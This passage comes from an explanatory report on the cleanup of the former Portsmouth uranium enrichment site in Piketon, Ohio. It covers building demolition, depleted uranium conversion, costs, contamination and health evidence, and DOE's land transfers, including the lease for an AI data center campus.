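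Pike County therefore gets a larger and more useful industrial site, but more contaminated soil goes into the permanent landfill. The plan also makes several jobs depend on one another, so a delay in any of them could hold up the others. The X-710 laboratory building, for example, stands on one of the plumes, in an area called the Five Unit. Crews have to demolish it before they can dig out the soil underneath, which goes into the landfill with debris from X-333. DOE plans to finish demolishing X-710 and start digging up two more landfill areas by September 2027.

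### How far demolition has got

| Building | State in late 2026 | Finish date in the earlier plan | Current finish date |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-326 | Demolished in 2022, except for its concrete slab | End of 2023 | Slab removal planned from fiscal 2027 |
| X-333 | Demolition under way since November 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| X-330 | Crews still removing equipment | End of 2029 | None in the 2027 budget request |

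The earlier dates come from a plan that DOE managers presented before demolition began. Demolition of X-326 ended in 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International, about a year ahead of the plan. At that point, DOE still expected the other two buildings to be down by 2030, according to ExchangeMonitor.

When demolition of X-333 started, DOE expected to finish in 2030 and saw opportunities to finish sooner, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Demolition of X-333 gets underway at Portsmouth* (2025). By June 2026 the expected finish had moved to 2031, four years later than in the original plan. DOE attributes the long duration to the building's size and structure and to technical challenges.

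X-330 is further behind. DOE's 2026 budget funded less work on the building, and the 2027 request would reduce it again. DOE also has no place yet to put the building's debris. It plans new landfill cells, but the 2027 request includes only $1 million for that project and nothing for construction.

Managers originally intended to demolish the buildings one after another, so crews would not have to leave and return. If they keep to that order, work on X-330 will start around 2031. Even if it goes faster than X-333, it is unlikely to finish before the mid-2030s. The Department of Energy reported that Tim Walsh, who heads EM, aims to complete more demolition at Piketon and Paducah by 2040. This schedule would fit that goal. Anyone who wants to build where X-330 stands will probably have to wait about ten years.

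### Converting the depleted uranium

DOE handles the DUF6 cylinders separately, through a conversion plant with its own contractor. Mission Conversion Services Alliance, a group led by the engineering company AtkinsRéalis, has been the operator at both Piketon and Paducah since October 2025. The conversion plant produces uranium oxide and a fluorine compound that DOE sells to help cover the cost.

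According to the Department of Energy (DOE), the Piketon plant had converted 4,500 cylinders by autumn 2026, more than 20 percent of the site's inventory. That percentage implies a total of fewer than 22,500 cylinders, but DOE reported 25,000 or more in 2017, which would make the share about 18 percent. By either total, roughly four-fifths of the cylinders have yet to be converted.

DOE expects the rest of the work to take up to 30 years. With as many as 18,000 cylinders left, the plant would have to convert about 600 a year to finish in that time. In 2025, DOE's office for the two sites reported converting more than 1,000 cylinders. To stay on schedule, Piketon would need to convert more than half that many each year. A project due for completion in 2027 should make the plant 10 to 15 percent more efficient.

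The oxide stays in storage on the site until DOE finds a use for it or sends it for disposal. Some has already gone to DOE's national laboratories and to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE national labs, NNSA using uranium oxide from DUF6 operations* (2026). At the April 2026 advisory board meeting, Diana Cahall objected to the oxide, saying it would go into weapons production.

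### What remains to be paid

DOE estimates that cleaning up the Portsmouth site will cost another $14 billion and expects to finish between fiscal years 2050 and 2060. D&D, which includes the soil and groundwater work, makes up most of that cost. DUF6 conversion takes longer and is the main reason for the late end date.

| | D&D | DUF6 conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cost | $10 billion | $4 billion |
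| DOE's estimate of the time needed | Up to 15 years | Up to 30 years |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $496 million | $78 million |
| Time needed at that rate of spending | About 20 years | About 51 years |

The last line, a simple division that ignores inflation, shows that the budget and the schedule do not match. To meet its own estimates, DOE would have to spend an average of about $670 million a year on D&D and $130 million on DUF6. It may expect some large costs to come later, such as disposing of the oxide. Otherwise, either Congress will have to provide more money or the work will take longer. The demolition contract also would not cover the full job, since its $5.87 billion ceiling is less than 60 percent of the D&D estimate.

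Piketon is still doing better on funding than most DOE cleanup sites. The 2027 request would raise its total funding by 3 percent, to $597 million, while cutting the overall budget of DOE's Office of Environmental Management by 5 percent.

The cost estimates may be too low. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup* (2019) examined all three former diffusion plants. DOE had spent about $15.5 billion on them by 2018 and expected to need at least another $28 billion. GAO judged that estimate unreliable and probably too low, but even that amount exceeded the balance of the dedicated cleanup fund by at least $25 billion. DOE's latest report to Congress on the fund, from May 2019, used cost estimates that were five or six years old.

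Later figures support GAO's judgment. DOE now estimates that D&D at Piketon and Paducah alone will cost $30 billion, more than its 2019 estimate for all three plants, although inflation explains part of the increase. DOE told GAO in July 2024 that it had completed a new cost estimate for the two sites. It had not given GAO the documents by that October, so GAO kept open three of its five recommendations, including the one on reliable cost estimates.

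### SB Energy's offer to help pay

More money could speed up the work, and SB Energy has said it will provide some. DOE's March 2026 announcement of the campus, *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site*, says the company has "committed to helping fund EM's accelerated environmental cleanup" at the site. It gives no amount or payment dates and does not mention a contract for the cleanup money.

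DOE officials were more cautious the following month. Jud Lilly told the advisory board that the company was "potentially helping accelerate cleanup" so that DOE could leave some areas sooner. He did not describe any payment.

The Portsmouth funding tables in the 2027 budget request, also published that April, list no private money. Walsh has spoken of accelerating cleanup across the country, but the request shows no sign of this, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Final SRS, Hanford cleanups remain far into future*.

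The pledge is a public statement of intent, and DOE's announcement and budget papers include no sum or contract. A signed agreement that named an amount and the work it would pay for would make it a commitment. The effect of the money would be easiest to see at X-330, because DOE plans to slow work there and has requested no funds to build the landfill cells that the building needs.

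## Judging what contamination remains

Arguments about contamination at Piketon often fail to separate what is in the ground, what leaves the site, and whether it has made anyone ill. Each question needs its own evidence. Well samples can show that solvent lies under a building, but not whether any of it reaches a neighbor. Low air releases measured this year don't show what people breathed in 1965.

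Most of the current figures come from the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Site Annual Site Environmental Report 2024* (2025), which draws on more than 7,000 samples of air, water, soil, plants and animals. A cleanup contractor told the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board in April 2026 to expect the 2025 edition that September or October. A public summary that high school students wrote for the Department of Energy (2026) still uses the 2024 data.

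### What is in the ground

Most of the polluted groundwater lies in the Gallia, the shallowest water-bearing layer under the plant. In most places a bed of shale slows its movement into the deeper layer. Ohio's drinking water standard allows 5 micrograms of TCE per liter, and DOE draws the edge of a plume at about that concentration.

| Plume | Location | Condition in 2024 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
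| X-749/X-120 | Around an old landfill near the southern boundary | Slowly shrinking, but rising in two wells | Underground barrier walls, collection trenches and extraction wells |
| Five-Unit Area | Beside and beneath the former X-326 | Little change | Excavation, plus five remaining extraction wells |
| Seven-Unit Area | Under the cleaning and maintenance buildings | Mostly stable or falling, but rising in one heavily polluted well | Pumps in two basements, with at least two extraction wells to come |
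| X-701B | Around a former holding pond | Rising at the northern edge | Chemicals mixed into the soil by 2011, and collection trenches |

Water from the heavily polluted well in the Seven-Unit Area contained 17,000 micrograms of TCE per liter, 3,400 times the drinking water standard. Nobody drinks that water, but TCE evaporates easily and can rise through soil and floors into indoor air. DOE found solvent vapors at levels that posed a health risk in parts of three of the area's buildings, X-700, X-705 and X-720. Ohio EPA required immediate action, and DOE now has to ventilate the buildings in summer, seal drains and sumps, run air purifiers in two of the buildings, and sample the indoor air every quarter.

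A fifth plume, at a former waste oil building called X-740, shows how hard TCE is to remove. In 1999 DOE planted more than 700 poplar trees there to draw the solvent out of the ground, but they did not work as expected. In 2008 crews injected chemicals to break down the TCE. Concentrations fell but returned to their earlier levels in 2009. A later treatment with emulsified oil, which feeds bacteria that break down the solvent, worked better. In 2021 DOE dug out most of the plume, but contamination in two of the seven wells that crews drilled there afterward still exceeds the drinking water standard.

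There may also be a new plume. TCE has been rising slowly for years near X-616, where the plant once kept chromium sludge, and in 2024 it passed 5 micrograms per liter in two more wells. The concentration in both wells fell back below that level in early 2025, and DOE planned further sampling.

DOE tracks this contamination through about 300 monitoring wells. In 2024 its treatment plants processed 16.3 million gallons of water and removed 5.6 gallons of TCE, mostly by blowing air through the water and passing it over activated carbon. That is nearly three million gallons of water for each gallon of solvent, so pumping is better at keeping plumes from spreading than at removing them. In May and June 2024, a fault at one plant led it to discharge water with up to 95 micrograms of TCE per liter, against a permit limit of 10. DOE corrected the fault, and later samples that year contained no TCE.

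DOE has left most of the waste in the old landfills in place, under engineered caps that keep people away from it and rainwater out. Ohio EPA reviews the remedies about every five years and found in its latest reviews that the caps were working. Monitoring at two landfills detected no new releases in 2024. At another, the Peter Kiewit landfill, two wells contained vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, above the cleanup goal, as in earlier years.

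Capped land differs from excavated land for a builder because a cap has to stay intact, which rules out foundations. Crews excavated two former oil disposal plots in the Five-Unit Area, removing the covers and all the contaminated soil down to the shale. DOE says those waste units no longer exist.

DOE has also restricted the use of groundwater beneath the site through a notice filed with the county. The site's well fields draw on a separate aquifer in the Scioto River valley, which DOE says has no connection to the plumes. DOE tests its water supply, but not the groundwater under the plant, for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals used in some firefighting foams.

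### What leaves the site

There is little sign that the plumes have reached neighboring land. In 2024, DOE found no TCE in its off-site wells at the southern edge of the X-749/X-120 plume, and no TCE or similar solvents where it samples the streams leaving the site. TCE in one well just inside the boundary was barely over the drinking water standard, at 5.11 micrograms per liter.

There is much less evidence from people's own taps. DOE sampled only two residential water supplies that year. Two other households dropped out because the owners had not renewed the agreements that let DOE onto their property. Neither of the sampled supplies showed an effect from the plant, but two homes are too few to represent a whole neighborhood.

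DOE expresses the combined releases of radioactive material as a dose in millirem, a unit that reflects radiation's effect on the body. It starts with emissions from vents and stacks, some measured and others estimated. A computer model developed for the US EPA then uses local weather data to calculate how the material spreads through the air, settles on the ground and gets into food. DOE adds the dose a person might receive from river water, sediment and soil, based on off-site samples.

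The result applies to a hypothetical neighbor with unusually high exposure. DOE assumes that this person stays outdoors all year at the most exposed home, eats locally produced food, swims in the Scioto River, and hunts or fishes nearby.

The total dose for 2024 was 0.088 millirem, compared with DOE's limit of 100 for the public. Airborne releases accounted for 0.083 millirem, well below the US EPA's separate limit of 10. An average American receives about 311 millirem a year from natural sources. Almost all the radioactivity released to the air came from the old plant and its cleanup, and very little came from the DUF6 conversion plant or Centrus.

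Before 2021 the annual dose was about 1 millirem, more than ten times higher. Most of that came from radiation passing through the walls of the DUF6 cylinders to a stretch of Perimeter Road that was open to the public. DOE closed that stretch in May 2021, and the dose from this source fell to zero by 2022. The cylinders are still there, so most of the reduction came from keeping people away from them.

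David Manuta, a former chief scientist at the plant, questioned the 2024 figure at the April 2026 advisory board meeting. He agreed that 0.088 millirem is tiny but objected to how DOE subtracts natural background radiation from its readings. When the background is high, the result is a small difference between two larger numbers, and its uncertainty can be large by comparison. He also said that an air sampler has to run for days or weeks because it may catch very few particles in an hour. He called for peer review, and the minutes record no reply to his comments.

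The point about subtraction is correct, but it has little effect on the total dose because about 94 percent of that comes from the emissions model. It matters more for DOE's cross-check using the air monitors, which gave 0.011 millirem. That check needs a reliable background station, and DOE's is in Otway, southwest of the plant. Federal health reviewers looked for the station in 2022 and could not find it. They put it about 30 miles from the plant, while DOE puts it at about 13.

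Manuta's concern about sampling time does not seem to apply to the routine monitoring. Steven Thompson, the contractor who presented the results, had told the same meeting that the samplers collect over set periods such as a day or a week. The uranium readings may even be slightly too high, because the filters contain some uranium before they are used and DOE does not correct for it.

A bigger limitation is that no process building came down in 2024, which fell between the demolitions of X-326 and X-333. The figure shows only that releases were low in a year of preparation. The 2025 and 2026 reports will be a better test of releases from open-air demolition.

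Outsiders can check some of DOE's work. The Ohio Department of Health samples the air at the same 18 stations as DOE, with its own equipment and a separate laboratory, and posts results every quarter. Both sets of results show similarly low levels.

### Zahn's Corner Middle School

The best-known dispute over releases began with one of these monitors, Station A41A, near Zahn's Corner Middle School and about a mile and a half from the site boundary. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), it detected neptunium-237 in September 2017 and americium-241, another reactor-made element, in 2018. The public learned of the neptunium only in March 2019, when DOE released its annual report for 2017.

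By then, residents were already collecting dust from the school and attics, along with soil and creek sediment. They sent the samples to Michael Ketterer, a scientist at Northern Arizona University. In April 2019 he reported enriched uranium inside the school and in some attics. He also found neptunium and plutonium in many places and concluded that they did not come from nuclear weapons test fallout.

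The school closed on May 14, 2019, about a week before the end of term. The school board's president, Brandon Wooldridge, cited the test results in explaining the decision in WOSU's *Piketon Residents Wrestle With Nuclear Plant's Legacy After School Closure* (2019). The district decided not to reopen the building that fall. It moved the fourth and fifth grades to an elementary school and the sixth grade to the junior and senior high school, according to WOSU's *Piketon Will Keep Middle School Closed After Radiation Scare* (2019).

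DOE's own team took 44 samples over the Memorial Day weekend, and one of the department's national laboratories analyzed them. In July DOE announced that it had found no radioactivity above natural levels and no health reason to keep the school closed. Local officials remained skeptical, according to WOSU's *Energy Department No Elevated Radioactivity At Piketon School* (2019). State health officials agreed with DOE, the Associated Press (2019) reported, but a university scientist who had found some of the earlier traces questioned DOE's method.

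Ketterer and DOE were partly answering different questions. Ketterer counted atoms to compare the proportions of different isotopes, or forms of the same element. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 for every 1,000 of uranium-238, so a higher proportion of uranium-235 points to an enrichment plant. DOE measured how much radioactive material was present and assessed whether it could hurt anyone. Dust can have isotope proportions that point to the plant and still contain far too little uranium to be dangerous.

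DOE and local health officials agreed to bring in a third party. Between 2020 and 2022, Ohio University and its contractors sampled public property within six miles of the site, an area where about 12,700 people lived in 2010. DOE then asked the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal public health agency, to review all the radiological data from 2016 to 2022.

ATSDR's *Evaluation of Environmental Radiological Sampling Data Collected from 2016 to 2022* (2024) concluded that off-site exposure in those years "is not expected to harm people's health." In 2019, the agency had estimated that breathing air with the 2017 level of neptunium for a year would give a dose of 0.3 millirem, about a thousandth of the dose from natural sources. At the school, it found that radioactive material on surfaces was below 0.1 percent of the allowable limit and that no air samples contained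 detectable neptunium, plutonium or americium.

Critics such as Lee Blackburn cite the review's findings for A41A, where average levels of neptunium, plutonium and uranium from 2016 to 2020 were above background. But a single high reading can raise an average, and ATSDR wrote in its 2019 letter that the September 2017 result was the only recent quarterly result in which neptunium exceeded the detection limit. The five-year average for neptunium was less than half a percent of the federal concentration limit that ATSDR used.

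The review gives Ketterer some support on the origin of the material. ATSDR found about 2.7 times as much radioactivity from uranium-234 as from uranium-238 in the air, whereas the two give off roughly equal radioactivity in natural uranium. It suggested this might be due to material from the diffusion process in local soil or demolition dust. But DOE had not asked ATSDR to identify the source, and it did not try to.

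ATSDR also left Ketterer's air and household dust results out of its health assessment because it could not calculate a dose from them. The air results gave radioactivity per gram of filter, with no record of how much air had passed through. The dust results gave proportions without the area each wipe had covered. These gaps in the data do not count for or against his findings.

The review is also seriously inconsistent about neptunium at station A6, in northwest Piketon. One table lists an average concentration below the level at the background station. Another lists a dose of 21.5 millirem a year, which would require a concentration about 4,000 times higher and would be more than twice the US EPA's limit for airborne releases. The dose is probably a calculation error, since the measured average does not support it. ATSDR should still correct it, because A6 is close to where people live.

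The conclusion is convincing for radioactive material outside the fence during the years reviewed. DOE, the state and the independent project all found low levels, and even the 2017 reading implies a very small dose. But the review does not cover chemicals, workers' exposures or anything before 2016. A 1996 ATSDR assessment found no apparent hazard to the public, but it did not consider neptunium or plutonium.

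### Whether anyone has been made ill

Some residents believe that the plant has caused many deaths. At the April 2026 meeting, Diana Cahall read figures from the Radiation and Public Health Project, a research group critical of nuclear power. The group put the cancer death rate in the Piketon area at 50 percent above the national average and the highest of Ohio's 88 counties. It also put deaths from all causes at 85 percent above average, and at more than double the average among people aged 25 to 54.

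If those figures are right, people around Piketon are dying much too young, but the figures are not clear evidence that radiation is the cause. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of American deaths. For cancer deaths to be up by 50 percent and all deaths by 85 percent, deaths from everything else would have to be up by more than 90 percent. Most of the excess deaths therefore have causes other than cancer. Smoking, drug overdoses, poverty and poor access to doctors can all raise death rates in this way, and a comparison between counties cannot separate their effects from those of a plant.

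Ohio's cancer registry is a better starting point because it records new diagnoses, whereas death rates also depend on how early doctors find a cancer and how well they treat it. Researchers can use it to check whether particular cancers are more common than expected, and whether they become more common closer to the site. To find the cause of a cluster, researchers would also need to know where people had lived, whether they smoked and what they had been exposed to.

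Gina Doyle, of Don't Dump on Us, says her group has spent years gathering some of this information, including names, dates, schools and exposures. She wants a full cancer cluster investigation that uses it. ATSDR said in 2019 that an epidemiological study was not warranted, because the doses were a tiny fraction of natural background.

For recent exposures, the arithmetic supports ATSDR. Radiation agencies commonly assume about five extra cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive 1,000 millirem. If all 12,700 people within six miles had received the 0.3 millirem that ATSDR estimated for the neptunium, the chance of even one extra cancer death among them would be about 1 in 500. Around 2,500 of them would be expected to die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect an effect that small.

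The argument is much weaker for people who lived there while the plant was running. Cancer can take decades to appear, and samples taken since 2016 cannot show what the plant released in the 1950s or 1970s. To answer Doyle's question, researchers would have to estimate those early releases from plant records and compare the estimates with residents' medical histories. That would be more useful than another round of current samples.

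Workers are easier to study than residents because employers kept records of where they worked and often of their exposure. Yiin and colleagues (2017) followed 29,303 people who had worked at the three American diffusion plants. The workers had lower death rates than the general public for most diseases, which is common in such studies because people fit enough to hold a job tend to be healthier than average. When the researchers compared workers with one another, higher internal doses were associated with more deaths from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and less clearly from kidney cancer. This is stronger evidence of harm than a county death rate, but these people handled uranium for a living, so the finding cannot simply be applied to the plants' neighbors.

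Some sick workers do not have to prove such a link to receive compensation. Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act, which Congress passed in 2000, diffusion plant employees can receive $150,000 and medical care if they worked at least 250 days before February 1992 in jobs that called for radiation monitoring and later developed one of the listed cancers. The government presumes that the work caused the cancer. Other workers can also claim, but they generally need an estimate of their dose or evidence that a toxic substance contributed to their illness.

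A payment therefore shows only that a worker met the conditions in the law, not that radiation caused that person's cancer, and the number of payments is a poor measure of how many people the plant harmed. The program does not cover people who only lived nearby.

In *Matthews v. Centrus Energy* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by residents over contamination from the plant. The residents had sued under Ohio law, and the court held that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear incidents, took the place of those claims. The court did not decide whether contamination had spread or made anyone ill. Neither the dismissal nor a compensation payment is evidence of whether the plant was safe.

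### What building on the site could change

DOE's low dose figures are for a site that the public mostly stays out of, but a campus would bring in tens of thousands of construction workers, some of them perhaps for years. DOE calculated the 0.088 millirem dose for a hypothetical person living outside the fence, so it is not an estimate for someone who works on the site.

The DUF6 cylinders are the clearest example. DOE can count their radiation as zero because it closed the nearby road. If construction traffic used that road again, or if crews worked full shifts beside the cylinder yards, the exposure would return. DOE would detect it, since it measures external radiation continuously at 29 places and reads the results every quarter. But someone would have to calculate a dose for the workers and keep them far enough away, because most of the cylinders will be there for decades.

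Digging is another risk because it raises dust, and where the soil contains uranium or other metals, workers would be the first to breathe it. DOE has 25 stations that test the air for radioactive material and seven that measure dust. Most of them are near the plant and the landfill or in the surrounding area, so they could miss a short release at one end of a building site. Crews would need soil tests before they start and monitors next to the work that show dust levels immediately.

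Builders would also have to manage groundwater near the plumes. Crews often pump it out of deep foundations, and pumping close to a plume can draw solvent toward the pit. The water would need treatment before anyone discharged it. The monitoring wells could show whether a plume was moving, but only if construction left them in place. When DOE excavated X-740, it first had to remove all but three of the wells there, and it did not install new ones until the following year.

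Finished buildings could have the same vapor problem as X-700 and X-705. A data center built over or close to a plume would need a barrier under its floor and regular tests of the indoor air. Installing a barrier during construction is far cheaper than adding one later. The site assessment that SB Energy's lease requires could show where barriers are needed if it tests soil vapor as well as soil and water.

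All of this depends on people seeing the results in time. Laboratory analysis takes about a month, but DOE's annual report comes out nine or ten months after the year ends. The public did not learn of the September 2017 neptunium reading for a year and a half. ATSDR recommended that DOE tell people promptly when a result exceeds a legal limit or rises well above its normal range. Until DOE does so routinely, the state's quarterly air data will be the earliest independent warning neighbors can get.

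## Releasing the land by deed and by lease

The Department of Energy (DOE) can release land at the Portsmouth site by deed or by lease. Between 2018 and 2025, it deeded about 354 acres to SODI, the local redevelopment nonprofit. It then leased 189 acres to a subsidiary of SB Energy for the campus. The rules for a deed are stricter, mainly because contamination may remain in the ground.

### The laws that apply

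Section 120(h) of CERCLA, the Superfund law, sets conditions for transferring federal land to anyone outside the government. It lets an agency deed land in three ways, depending on the land's history.

Land with no known release of hazardous substances or petroleum products is the easiest to transfer. The agency searches the records, inspects the parcel and asks the regulator to agree that it is uncontaminated. At Portsmouth that regulator is the state, because the site is not on the Superfund National Priorities List. The deed must still commit the United States to any cleanup that later proves necessary.

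A stricter test applies where hazardous substances were stored for a year or more, spilled or buried. The deed must then contain a covenant (a binding promise) that the government has taken all the remedial action needed to protect people and the environment. The government must also promise to do any further cleanup and keep a right of access to do it. Some contamination can remain. A system that pumps and treats groundwater counts as completed action once the agency has built it and shown that it works, even if it has to run for decades.

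An agency can also ask to transfer land before finishing the cleanup, which is called early transfer. At Portsmouth, this would need the approval of Ohio's governor. The agency must show that the land is safe for the buyer's intended use, invite public comments, restrict risky uses in the deed and commit to a cleanup schedule. Bechtel Jacobs, then a cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge, prepared such a request for a parcel at the former enrichment site there and revised it after comments from federal and state regulators and the public.

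Leases avoid the hardest of these conditions. CERCLA exempts them from the covenant that cleanup is complete, however long the lease runs.

The Hall Amendment, which Congress passed in 1993, allows DOE to lease land it does not currently need at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. The basic term can be no longer than ten years, but DOE may add an option to renew for longer if the energy secretary finds that this would promote national security or the public interest. Before signing, DOE must get the state's agreement that the condition of the land and the terms of the lease are safe. If the state does not answer within 60 days, DOE can sign anyway.

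A DOE regulation, 10 CFR Part 770, sets out how DOE sells or leases land at defense nuclear sites to promote economic development. Anyone who wants a parcel submits a proposal that describes the intended use, the expected jobs, the price and the financing. DOE can accept less than market value. It can also agree to cover claims against the new owner or tenant for harm from contamination that DOE's activities caused. DOE must notify the defense committees of Congress at least 30 days before a transfer.

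### From survey to deed

A title transfer starts when someone requests a parcel and DOE decides it no longer needs the land. DOE then prepares an environmental baseline survey. According to the department, the survey covers the parcel's earlier owners and uses, activities on neighboring land, and any hazardous materials that are present or were stored or released there. DOE uses the survey to judge whether the land is safe for its planned use, and regulators must agree before the transfer can go ahead.

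SODI's first parcel took three years to get through this process, from 2015 to 2018, according to SODI's article *jobs in heavy industry could follow*. The parcel was a fairly easy case because it was 80 acres of open land, in the southeast of the site next to Perimeter Road, that had once held an airstrip, a helicopter pad and a storage yard for clean surplus and salvage. The Department of Energy's *EM Set to Transfer First Parcel at Portsmouth Site* (2018) lists the last stages as a review that included Ohio EPA, approval by Energy Secretary Rick Perry, and 60 days of congressional review. DOE and SODI signed the documents in July 2018.

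SODI's vice president, Dan Minter, said that some companies interested in the land had been unable to wait for it, according to the Portsmouth Daily Times' *DOE formally turns over 80 acres* (2018). DOE had tried to let SODI start sooner by clearing a temporary lease or license in August 2016. This would let SODI plan and market the land and open a commercial laboratory on part of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Application of a Categorical Exclusion (CX)* (2016).

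Some people on Facebook suggested that the land DOE was handing over was contaminated. SODI's director, Steve Shepherd, replied that he was confident in its condition and that it was Ohio EPA's job to check. Piketon's mayor, Billy Spencer, called the transfer "useless" because he doubted that any company would come, but SODI later sold 80 acres to an energy developer.

A deed can also limit what the new owner does. The ban on using groundwater under the site still applies after a transfer. DOE planned further deed restrictions to protect two archaeological sites. It ruled out housing because it is cleaning the site only to an industrial standard.

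### How a lease differs

| | Deed | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Owner afterward | The new holder | The United States |
| Cleanup beforehand | Complete, unless the land is uncontaminated or the governor agrees to a delay | Need not be complete, but the state has a say on whether the planned use is safe |
| Old contamination found later | The government must clean it up | The government remains liable as owner, and the lease can settle access and delays |
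| New contamination | The new owner is responsible | The tenant is responsible |
| Duration | Permanent | Up to ten years, plus any renewal |
| Time taken at Piketon | Three years for the first parcel | Less than six months from environmental clearance to a signed lease for the campus land |

The last row understates the time a lease takes because it leaves out any negotiations before the clearance. But leasing has also moved quickly at DOE's sister site in Paducah, Kentucky. The Department of Energy (2025) cleared a lease of about 100 acres there on July 3, 2025. By August it had an agreement with General Matter, a nuclear fuel company, for a 100-acre parcel at the site.

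Responsibility for contamination is harder to divide under a lease than it appears in the table. A tenant who digs up polluted soil and spreads it may become liable for some of the damage. Both sides therefore need a good record of the land's condition before the tenant starts work, because without one they could argue for years about who caused the contamination.

In 2017, DOE considered releasing land at Portsmouth only by lease or license and rejected the idea. Under a lease, DOE would keep the land and need staff to manage its tenants. DOE also thought financing buildings would be more complicated for tenants who did not own the land, which would make the site less competitive. Complicated financing is a serious drawback for a data center developer that has to raise billions of dollars. DOE nevertheless chose a lease for by far the largest project proposed for the site, and SODI now includes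 lease options in its plans.

### The 2017 assessment

DOE's arguments against leasing come from the environmental assessment it prepared for the transfers to SODI. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. An assessment is the middle level of review, shorter than a full environmental impact statement. It ends either in a finding that the effects would not be significant or in a decision to study them further.

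DOE did not know in 2017 who would want the land, so it assumed a range of industrial and commercial uses and estimated their combined effects. The assessment covered the release of up to 3,677 acres in stages over about 30 years. That was the whole site except for the 100 acres that the landfill for demolition waste will permanently occupy. DOE classed about 2,577 acres as undeveloped. About 1,550 of those would be easy to build on, while wetlands, steep slopes and utility lines would make building on the rest more expensive.

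The Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2017) completed the review that June. DOE had taken public comments for three and a half months and received 47 submissions, 32 of them supportive. It promised to compare each future transfer with the assessment and to do more analysis if a proposed use went beyond what it had studied.

An AI campus would go well beyond the development DOE assessed. DOE's examples of likely uses included factories, warehouses, laboratories, offices and solar farms, but not data centers. It concluded that development would have a negligible effect on traffic and none on population, and would require only minor utility upgrades. Those conclusions made sense for an industrial park that filled up gradually, but not for a 10-gigawatt project that could bring more than 30,000 construction workers.

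The assessment also did not cover the type of agreement DOE made with SB Energy. It allowed DOE to lease a parcel as a step toward transferring title, but excluded a lease on its own. The Department of Energy's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Final Environmental Assessment* (2015) was broader and covered leases and easements as well as title transfers.

### The land that SODI received

SODI received its second parcel, of about 226 acres, in January 2023 and its third in April 2025. Howe (2025), in *Collaborative Efforts to Inform DOE EM Cleanup*, reported that the third parcel is about 48 acres. The Department of Energy's *Portsmouth, Paducah Sites Drive U.S. Energy, Innovation in 2025* (2025) gives only the new total, more than 350 acres. The three parcels add up to about 354 acres, or 9 percent of the 3,777 acres that DOE owned before the transfers.

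SODI has agreed to sell most of this land, or has already sold it, to three energy companies.

| Company | Land from SODI | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trillium H2Power | 80 acres, bought in December 2023 | A 500-megawatt gas power plant, then a hydrogen plant |
| Oklo | More than 200 acres, under a purchase agreement by September 2025 | Small nuclear reactors |
| Hecate Energy | An option on 50 acres, which the two sides were revising in 2025 | Battery storage connected to the regional grid |

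Together, these deals cover at least 330 of the 354 acres. That leaves at most 24 acres, but Hecate has said it would like another 100, and Trillium has also asked for more land. To satisfy them, SODI will have to wait for DOE to release more parcels.

Trillium plans to use its hydrogen to make ammonia and nitrogen for industry. An article reprinted in PORTSfuture's *PORTS Site Redevelopment Overview* (2025) put the investment at $1.8 billion and said construction could start in 2026. It also dated the land sale to 2022, but Howe's date of December 2023 is more reliable because her program at Ohio University works directly with SODI and the developers. Gas supply is a problem for Trillium. SODI's Kevin Shoemaker told the Portsmouth Site Specific Advisory Board in April 2026 that only a six- to eight-inch gas line served the site and that any gas-fired project would need a larger supply.

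Oklo's plans have grown from the two reactors described in earlier accounts. Shoemaker told the board that he understood 12 to 16 reactors to be under discussion, each of about 75 megawatts. Together they would total 900 to 1,200 megawatts. The upper figure matches the 1.2-gigawatt project that Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, described in the summer of 2026. Meta is supporting the project with an advance payment and wants the electricity for its own data centers. The first reactors would start no earlier than 2030.

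### The lease for the campus

DOE used a different arrangement, a lease, for SB Energy. On November 17, 2025, its environmental compliance officer, Ryan Callihan, signed a *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* clearing the lease of 189 acres that DOE called the Batch 1 property. The form cited Section 120(h), the Hall Amendment and Part 770 as the legal basis. It did not name a tenant or mention data centers.

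A second Department of Energy (DOE) *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form*, which Callihan signed on April 29, 2026, names a tenant, the SB Energy subsidiary Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, which had by then leased the land for an "AI/Cloud Campus". The lease was therefore signed between the dates of the two forms. A few months later, Latitude Media wrote that the campus depended on a data center lease that nobody had signed. That description fits a separate agreement, under which SB Energy would rent the campus to OpenAI, but not SB Energy's own lease from DOE.

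According to the April form, the company is to use the first phase of the lease to find out whether the campus is feasible and what permits, design and construction it would need. The lease requires a "substantially complete" environmental site assessment, and DOE had to clear that work before it could go ahead. So the company leased the land before the assessment was finished.

That order is legal because DOE does not have to show that cleanup is complete before it signs a lease. It can also be sensible, since a company has more reason to pay for drilling and laboratory tests once it has a right to the land. But the assessment could reveal polluted soil or solvent vapor that would change the layout of the campus or add to its cost.

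DOE could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a baseline survey. DOE says it prepared one for the planned transfer of a parcel at Paducah and revised it after comments from the US EPA. Neither form for the Batch 1 property mentions a baseline survey. The forms also do not record whether Ohio agreed to the lease, as the Hall Amendment requires, or let the 60 days run out.

It is unclear even whether DOE considers the land contaminated. The Portsmouth form cites all of Section 120(h), which covers both uncontaminated and contaminated property. By contrast, the Department of Energy's *CX-270955* (2026), for a lease of about 188 acres at Paducah, cites the part on land where hazardous substances have been present. The difference may just be in the drafting.

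The forms do not show where the 189 acres are, or even which side of Perimeter Road they are on. They are more likely to be outside the road, because DOE has long expected to release that land first and most of the demolition is inside. A parcel there would be away from the demolition in the middle of the site, where one process building is already gone and two remain. It could still be near a plume, since one of the four plumes is near the southern boundary.

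The name "Batch 1" suggests that DOE expects to lease more land later. The 189 acres leased so far are about 5 percent of the original site. If a signed lease counts as release, DOE has finished releasing them. The campus also uses private land, which DOE does not need to release.

### Was a categorical exclusion enough?

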